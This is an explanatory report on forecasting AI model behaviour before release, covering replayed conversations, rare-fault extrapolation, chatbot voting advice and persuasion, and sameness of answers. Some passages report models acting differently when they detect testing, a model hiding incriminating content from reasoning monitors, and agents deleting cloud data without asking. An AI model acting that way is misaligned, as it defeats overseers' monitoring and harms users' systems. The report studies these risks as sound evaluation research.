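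The search for unknown faults has had one success, and it was in retrospect: the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of fault. Under the researchers' assumptions, this rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 answers. They assume, among other things, that the audit never misses a fault that occurs ten or more times in its sample, but one detected fault is weak evidence for that.

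### Where the errors came from

The researchers write r(X → Y) for the rate of a fault when model X answers conversations that people began with model Y, and r(X) for the real rate once X is in use. To locate the errors, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

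The factor r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) measures the effect of using old conversations, since the model and the software are the same in both. The factor r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) measures how far the simulated conditions differed from the real product. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate answers differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed the difference.

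That is encouraging for the method, because OpenAI can repair its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the four models were versions of much the same product, and a release that lets people do something new would change the conversations. Many rates also varied more over the weeks that a single model was in use than between models. Changes to the system prompt explain some of this variation, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

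Agents are harder to replay because they edit files, run programs and send requests. An unreleased agent that repeated a past task on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model simulate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool results and read-only access to online services. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the runs apart.

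### Whether models notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that this awareness had already affected some alignment test results. Replayed conversations contain fewer clues because real people wrote them. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests. It recognised conventional tests almost every time, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

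The advantage has shrunk with newer models, at least for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 of the company's employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI trusts the judge's comparison more than the awareness rates because several different models had produced the original runs.

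When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring only if models write their suspicions down. The same system card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The graders for dishonesty in the ChatGPT study also read the model's reasoning, so they could also miss faults that a later model left out of its reasoning.

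### Replaying public conversations

People outside a company usually cannot see its users' conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection. In 2023 and 2024, its compilers offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats published anonymously. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders would also not see the model's reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

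An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to find out roughly which faults are common, but it would be little use for deciding between two similar models. WildChat may also work less well for testing other companies' models, since all its chats were with ChatGPT.

### Faults too rare to appear

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in 1 million simulated conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100 cases. If no cases appeared in the simulation, that would show only that the rate is probably below 3 per million.

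Even with more computing power, a developer would struggle to measure very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, the developer would need to replay 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Estimating its rate to within about 10% would require around 100 cases, and therefore a billion conversations. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about 1 fault in 200,000 messages.

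*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A model might refuse two queries when asked each one once, but give a harmful answer to the first once in ten thousand attempts and to the second once in a billion. Most tests would miss this difference because they record only whether one answer was harmful. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to estimate how fast the risk grows as the number of queries rises.

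To extrapolate, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should score close to the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives that level:

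Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The corresponding probability p is exp(−exp(−Q(n))), so −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries, 1.8 for 100,000 and 1.2 for a million. The worst query in a million would get a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time, even though no query in the test had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

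Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error here, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

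The same probabilities give the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A model can be likely to fail at least once across many queries even when each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### When the extrapolation fails

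The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. The researchers needed the true values for comparison, so they checked forecasts of the worst query only up to 90,000 queries and forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer only up to 500,000, far fewer than the billions a popular chatbot receives.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven models on toxic messages from WildChat and found that the forecasts were too low for all of them. The risk was the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. Such forecasts can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of message that the test lacks, because a line fitted to other messages does not account for it. A better formula would not help, so Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself to make its tail of risks more predictable. In two artificial tasks,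 this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Other researchers make faults more common on purpose and then correct for the increase, a technique called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. If a particular harmful answer is a hundred times as likely from the altered model as from the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for leading commercial models.

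*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the inputs that cause errors instead of altering the model. In one type of school maths problem, 82% of a model's errors occurred when a certain fraction in the question was 2/7. Concentrating on such inputs reduced the number of answers needed to measure a failure rate by a factor of up to 156. This clustering also matters for collective risk, because people who ask the same error-prone question will tend to get the same wrong answer.

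A third approach needs neither access to the model's internals nor known failures. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a severe fault in stages. For example, they find the worst tenth of inputs, then the worst tenth among inputs like those, and so on, reaching a probability of 1 in 10,000 after four stages. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncontrollably long answers, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. But they generated the inputs mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often a fault will occur in real use.

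Replayed conversations could supply the realistic mix of inputs that this last method lacks. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than others and then correcting the total to account for this. Suppose that a fault with a rate of 1 in 10 million occurs only in an identifiable 1% of conversations. Within that 1%, its rate is 1 in 100,000, so a million replays would contain about ten cases, while a million replays drawn from all conversations would probably contain none. This works only for dangers that the developer can already locate, not for those that a new ability creates.

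### What the replay holds fixed

Grading answers one at a time is enough when the total harm is the sum of the harm from each answer. But two models with the same forecast rate of wrong answers can do very different damage. A hundred wrong answers to unrelated questions mostly harm only the people who asked, while a hundred answers that recommend the same wrong dose of the same drug may cause a shortage or a cluster of poisonings.

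Replaying past conversations also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Suppose the new model makes 15 errors per 100,000 medical questions, down from 20, and that people trust it more and ask it 50% more medical questions. A replay of last month's conversations would show the 25% fall in errors per question but not the 12.5% rise in total errors.

No user reads the new answers, and the conversation stops after one reply, so a simulation cannot show whether the person would have followed the advice, repeated it to a friend or come back the next day. The researchers tried simulating several further turns and found no meaningful gain in accuracy. But they were forecasting how often single answers contain a fault, so we can learn little from that result about dependence on a chatbot, which develops over months.

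### Scoring the answers as a set

The replayed answers contain more information than the fault rates. OpenAI says the method could simulate "any deployment-time model property", and some properties can only be seen across many answers. For example, a developer could group replayed conversations in which people face the same decision and compare what the old and new models tell them.

Variety is one such property. Suppose many users ask which of three investment funds to choose. If the old model recommends the funds in the proportions 40:30:30, the chance that two randomly chosen users get the same recommendation is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%. If the new model's proportions are 80:10:10, the chance is 66%. All three funds may be sensible choices, so a grader who read the answers one by one would find nothing wrong.

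A lean shared across many answers would show up in the same way. Suppose 10,000 replayed conversations concern a disputed policy, and the share of answers favouring one side rises from 50% with the old model to 53% with the new one. Each answer might pass a test for balance, but the difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Such scores would be imprecise for rare subjects, because a subject that comes up once in 10,000 conversations provides only 100 examples in a million, too few to detect a shift of three percentage points. People in different circumstances should often get different advice, so the developer would have to compare both models on the same conversations. The grader is also a language model, so it may share the bias it is supposed to detect. The old model is a convenient baseline, but it isn't neutral. If both models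 push everyone towards the same fund, the comparison shows no change.

A developer's own logs also don't show how rival models would have answered. WildChat is public, so an auditor could replay its conversations with models from several companies and count how often the models make the same mistake or give the same recommendation. This would help measure monoculture across the market.

For crowding, the replayed answers supply only one of the numbers a developer needs. In the two-road example, a replay would show that the model directs all thousand drivers to the main road, but not how many would follow its advice or how quickly the road would fill up.

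## Voting advice and political persuasion on the scale of an electorate

About a week before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), urged voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose (*AP warns*, 2025). It had tested four well-known chatbots. In over 56% of cases, they put either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

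### What the Dutch authority measured

StemWijzer and Kieskompas are Dutch voting aids that ask people about 30 policy questions and compare their answers with the parties' positions. The authority used statements from these aids to build voter profiles, each matching the positions of one party. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (from the French company Mistral), asked for the three most suitable parties, and compared the advice with the party that the profile matched. There were 200 profiles per party, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). If the authority covered all 15 parties that won seats in 2023, a perfect adviser would have put one of the two favourites first in about 13% of cases.

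The authority's later report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which the chatbots sent most progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones to the PVV. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts their shares at 25% and 30%. Parties in the centre did badly, and the chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) first, even for profiles that exactly matched the party's views. The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a prominent party at the right end of the spectrum may be a "safe choice" for a model that predicts likely text, and that models can fail to distinguish between similar parties. This is plausible, but the test could not confirm it.

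Many of these answers would pass if graded one at a time, since GroenLinks-PvdA is a defensible suggestion for a left-wing voter even if a smaller party fits slightly better. The authority found the pattern by comparing hundreds of answers with the voter profiles behind them. This comparison required only publicly available products, so a developer could do the same before release.

However, the result depends on the question. *AI knows who you should vote for*, from IO+, describes a smaller test in which 47 employees of the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked four chatbots which party to vote for if they wanted the country to do well. ChatGPT named D66, a centrist liberal party, in three quarters of cases, although D66 seldom came first in the authority's test. Grok usually recommended the conservative-liberal VVD, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. A developer would therefore need to know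 how voters phrase their questions as well as what they believe.

The authority concluded that chatbots are unsuitable as voting aids because nobody can check how they arrive at their advice. It called on providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Providers had earlier said they were taking measures to prevent this, but the authority found that the measures often failed.

In February 2026 the authority extended its warning to the municipal elections in March. By then, other people had also built local voting aids on language models, and news reports said that some recommended parties that were not standing. In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a set of written answers to parliament, the interior minister said that one such website ran on Claude and that its creator had since taken it offline. The October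 test was one reason he had started talks with chatbot companies about their responsibilities. But no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids, and he did not know how many people had used them.

### From advice to votes

The Dutch test, like a replay of past conversations, shows what chatbots advise but not what people do with the advice. If 10 million people vote, 10% of them ask a chatbot, and 3% of those change their vote as a result, 30,000 votes change. The 3% is an assumption, but the 10% is realistic for the Netherlands, where about one in ten people told AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, that they were likely to ask AI for election advice.

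If all 30,000 voters move to the same side, that side gains 0.3% of the total vote. If each instead moves independently and at random between two sides, A and B, each adds one vote to A's total or takes one away. The standard deviation of A's net change is then √30,000, or about 173 votes, so A gains or loses fewer than 200 votes about three times out of four.

More generally, if each of the m voters moves to A with probability q, A's expected net gain is m(2q − 1), with a standard deviation of 2√(mq(1 − q)).

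| Chance that a changed vote goes to A | A's expected net gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 173 |
| 51% | 600 | 173 |
| 53% | 1,800 | 173 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 170 |
| 100% | 30,000 | 0 |

(If A and B are the only two parties, A's lead changes by twice its net gain, because B loses every vote that A wins.)

Even a 51:49 split produces an expected gain more than three times the standard deviation. The expected gain from a lean grows in proportion to the number of users, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number, so the lean matters more as more people use the model. For the same reason, a crowd's correlated errors do not cancel out. A benchmark that counts unsuitable recommendations could help estimate the 30,000, but not q.

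With many parties, the effect is smaller than in the extreme case. If the 30,000 voters followed the proportions in the Dutch test, the PVV would gain 9,000 votes and GroenLinks-PvdA 7,500, minus any they lost to other parties. At this turnout, each of the 150 seats in the Dutch parliament corresponds to about 67,000 votes, so the shift would probably move one seat at most. It could still matter in a race for first place. In the actual election, D66 beat the PVV by only about 30,000 votes.

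### How far a conversation moves people

Persuasion experiments help in judging whether 3% is realistic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move each participant towards a set position in a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

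Participants' agreement rose by 9.4 points on average compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at first. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies, in a study that appeared in Nature the same day. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In similar experiments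 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

A person can move from 20 to 30 on such a scale and still vote the same way. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, gave figures for changes in stated votes in an interview in The Star's *Studies* (2025). About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed the party or candidate they said they would vote for, as did one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. If these changes fade at the same rate in all three countries, about 3% of the Canadian and Polish participants and 1.3% of the Americans would still have changed their vote a month later. These chatbots had instructions to persuade, and every participant talked with one, so the assumed 3% is high for ordinary voting advice.

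A chatbot can also influence people without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered American voters each discussed politics with one of three models that had no instructions to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead over the Republican grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Because this compares the same people before and after, some of the change may come simply from discussing the election. The result still matters because the three models came from different companies, and a lean they share would not cancel out across their users.

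### What raises persuasion, and what happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and Tappin's team gave the models eight strategies. The most effective was to provide many facts and a lot of evidence. This had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction ("Be as persuasive as you can"). Telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values was less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point on average.

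Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds only 1.6 points.

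The most persuasive combinations were less accurate. An automatic check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' factual claims across the study as mostly accurate. The share fell from 78% to 62% when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the strategy of giving many facts. For the most persuasive conditions, the researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model that has to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

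In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. An average accuracy score would not show this difference.

An ordinary update can change a model's persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. This is a good reason to measure persuasion before each release, not just once per model family.

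Newer models can out-argue experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A model's speed also lets it talk to a whole electorate, which no team of debaters could do.

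Changing people's opinions and getting them to act are different tasks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. The factual strategy, among the best at changing opinions, was the worst of eight at getting signatures.

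In the first experiment, the effects on opinions and on signatures had a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be moderate. Even so, a developer that ranks models by how much they change opinions may miss the ones that are best at getting people to act.

### Why the effect may be smaller in a real campaign

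The participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot, which most voters have little reason to do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people used a chatbot in ordinary life while it followed hidden instructions to argue for political views when it had an opening. After eight weeks, it had changed their views very little. Few conversations offered an opening, the chatbot did not always use them, and its arguments did not always persuade. To have a larger effect, a company would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either change would make the influence easier to notice.

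This is better evidence about everyday use than a survey experiment, and it should lower estimates of what a chatbot's owner could achieve in secret. It is less reassuring about voting advice, because people who ask which party to choose give the chatbot a chance to persuade them. Small effects are also hard to rule out. Suppose a chatbot raises one side's share of the vote from 50% to 50.5% among a million users, which gives that side 5,000 extra votes. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

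Participants in the experiments usually heard one chatbot argue for one position, but in an election rival campaigns can both use AI, and the effects of their chatbots would partly cancel. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot had more than twice the effect of the pro-Trump one, so equal use by both campaigns could still have favoured Harris. And when one company's chatbot gives similar advice to everyone, there may be no opposing chatbot to balance it.

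Many users already agree with what a chatbot tells them. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot only slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported its candidate. It could still affect whether they vote. In the petition experiments, the effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of turnout, studies that count only converted opponents will underestimate the effect on an election. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers warn against assuming that the result extends to more demanding behaviour.

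Suspicion also weakens persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they learned beforehand that a chatbot intended to persuade them. The effect held for both the more and less persuadable of 60 policy positions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. Suspicion offers little protection, however, against a lean that users do not notice, such as the one in the Dutch test.

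The evidence is less clear on how chatbots' persuasiveness compares with that of conventional campaigning. Waldron reports that the effect on likely Trump voters was about four times that of television-era political advertising in tests from 2016 and 2020. But in an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. That direct comparison is more reliable than one between separate studies, although it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed.

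### What developers test

Anthropic published an automated test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the two requests in each pair come from opposite political sides. One might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better, and the other for the same essay about the Republicans' approach. An automatic grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Both models were already on the market, but a developer can run the test before release because it requires only a model's answers.

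Comparing answers in pairs is better than scoring them separately because it reveals one-sided refusals. But the total score doesn't show whether the uneven pairs favour the same side. A score of 95% leaves about 68 uneven pairs out of 1,350, whether 34 favour each side or all 68 favour one. The Dutch authority found that chatbots sent 25% of profiles to a party on the left and 30% to one on the right, but neglected the parties in between. A comparison of left and right could also miss that neglect, because the two shares look fairly balanced.

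OpenAI described a similar test in October 2025, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The test measures five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. The effect of those answers would depend on how many there were and whether they were biased in the same direction.

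Both tests measure properties of answers, not their effect on each person or on a population. Measuring the effect per person requires experiments with people, which are also the natural way to test for harmful manipulation, a risk that EU law names separately. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) shows how testers can compare models in this way. The study randomly assigned Americans to talk with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 about the minimum wage or immigration, and compared them with people who had no such conversation. The researchers chose which side the chatbots argued for, so the results concern what a model can do on request, not which way it leans when a voter asks for advice.

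A developer could estimate the effect on an electorate by combining three measurements. A test like the Dutch one, with profiles weighted to match the electorate, would show which parties gain from the model's advice. An experiment in which the model gives ordinary advice, without instructions to persuade, would show how many people follow it. Usage data would show how many voters ask for advice, although the developer may not have this data for products that other companies have built on its model. The estimate would be rough, since people may use chatbots differently just before an election, but it would at least show whether 30,000 affected votes would be scattered or all go to one side.

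Such an estimate would also go out of date whenever the company changed the system prompt. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* proposes that independent auditors repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. Auditors could do this after release without access to the model's internals, and if they recorded the direction of each change, they could also see whether several companies' chatbots were shifting the same way.

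## Similar answers to everyone: the Infinity-Chat study

A tester can list the parties in an election and count how often a chatbot recommends each one, but there is no such list of possible answers to a request for a story, a slogan or a research topic. If a chatbot answers these requests similarly for everybody, it may cause homogenization, a fall in the variety of texts, ideas or decisions across a population. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a collection of real questions, to measure how varied models' answers are. The paper received a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

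### Why a quality score cannot detect the problem

Suppose ten research teams each ask a chatbot how to tackle the same problem. Graders give every idea it offers 8 out of 10, and each idea has a 30% chance of working. An idea that works for one team works for all of them.

| | All ten teams get the same idea | Each team gets a different idea |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 8 | 8 |
| Expected number of teams that succeed | 3 | 3 |
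| Chance that at least one team succeeds | 30% | 97% |

If every team uses the same idea, they all succeed or all fail. With ten ideas that work or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7¹⁰, about 3%. The average score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the answers differ. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) similarly argues that AI can improve each student essay while making all of them more alike, and that grades for quality cannot show this similarity.

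### How Infinity-Chat works

Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-4o to identify 26,070 open-ended questions, which have many reasonable answers, and 8,817 closed ones. Creative writing made up 58% of the open-ended questions and brainstorming 15%. To check the classification, they showed 100 of the questions to three people each, and a majority judged 89 of them to be open-ended.

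More than 70 models then answered 100 of the questions, 50 times each. The paper reports on 25 of these models in detail.

To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If x and y are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is

x · y / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. Averaging this over all 1,225 pairs among one model's 50 answers measures repetition within the model. Averaging it over pairs of answers from two different models measures how alike the models are.

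Models often repeated themselves when asked the same question more than once. For 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

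In the paper's best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### What counts as too similar

The high scores are hard to interpret because answers to the same question share a topic, a format and many words even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same question with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but a score of 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

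Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In the answers from the 43 models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Among 15 newer models, the figures were 81% and 14%. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than the two main groups in the original description. If anything, this correction makes the repetition look worse.

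Another measurement suggests the models are still some way from being interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if the models' answers were indistinguishable.

The original study did not collect human answers. This matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that nearly always does so may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

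### A human baseline in 13 languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) added a comparison with people. It used 390 questions in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote both questions and answers. Each question had about three human answers. The researchers had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answer each question 50 times.

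| Two answers to the same question from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from a single model were more alike than those from different people in all 13 languages. Answers from different models were also more alike than people's in every language except Basque, which the models handled badly. Across the other languages too, the gap between a model and people tended to be larger where the model translated well. The study cannot show that better language skills cause the loss of variety, but it gives no reason to expect more capable models to solve the problem.

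The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but length does not explain the gap. The gap barely changed when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and compared short strings of letters instead of embeddings. Some of the gap may still come from a shared writing style rather than shared ideas. The study also left out the leading commercial models, and ten of its 13 languages are European.

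### Why temperature and a new supplier help little

A model gives each possible next word a probability. The temperature setting, T, makes unlikely words more or less common by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model continues "Time is a" with "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10% of the time when T = 1. Doubling the temperature lowers the share of "river" only to 75%. The higher temperature also applies to every later word, where the unlikely options are often mistakes, so the text can become incoherent before the ideas become varied.

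Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but let the models choose only among the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. This common setting itself reduces variety. In the example, it would make the model always write "river". They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, which excludes words that are much less likely than the most likely one. With those settings, 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7.

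Schaeffer and colleagues reply that earlier experiments give no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They tried rewording the request, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the best wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A company could easily put such wording into its system prompt, although nobody has shown that the answers remain as good. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also cites research in which collections of AI texts gained new content more slowly than collections of human texts, even after changes to prompts and settings.

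Switching supplier increases the variety of answers more than raising the temperature does, but not to the level found among different people. In the multilingual study, switching models closed about half of the gap between a single model and different people. That study's models came from only five families, and a user who switches once still gets the new model's usual answer.

The benefit of switching models may also be shrinking. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On Infinity-Chat questions, the average similarity between models from different companies rose only slightly, from about 0.66 to 0.68. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, it rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.6. The study treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so longer lists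 or a shared format could explain part of this rise.

### Reward models and differing tastes

Training may contribute to the sameness. Developers train language models using scores from reward models, which are programs that predict how much people will like an answer. To test reward models, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements. For each of 50 questions, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers.

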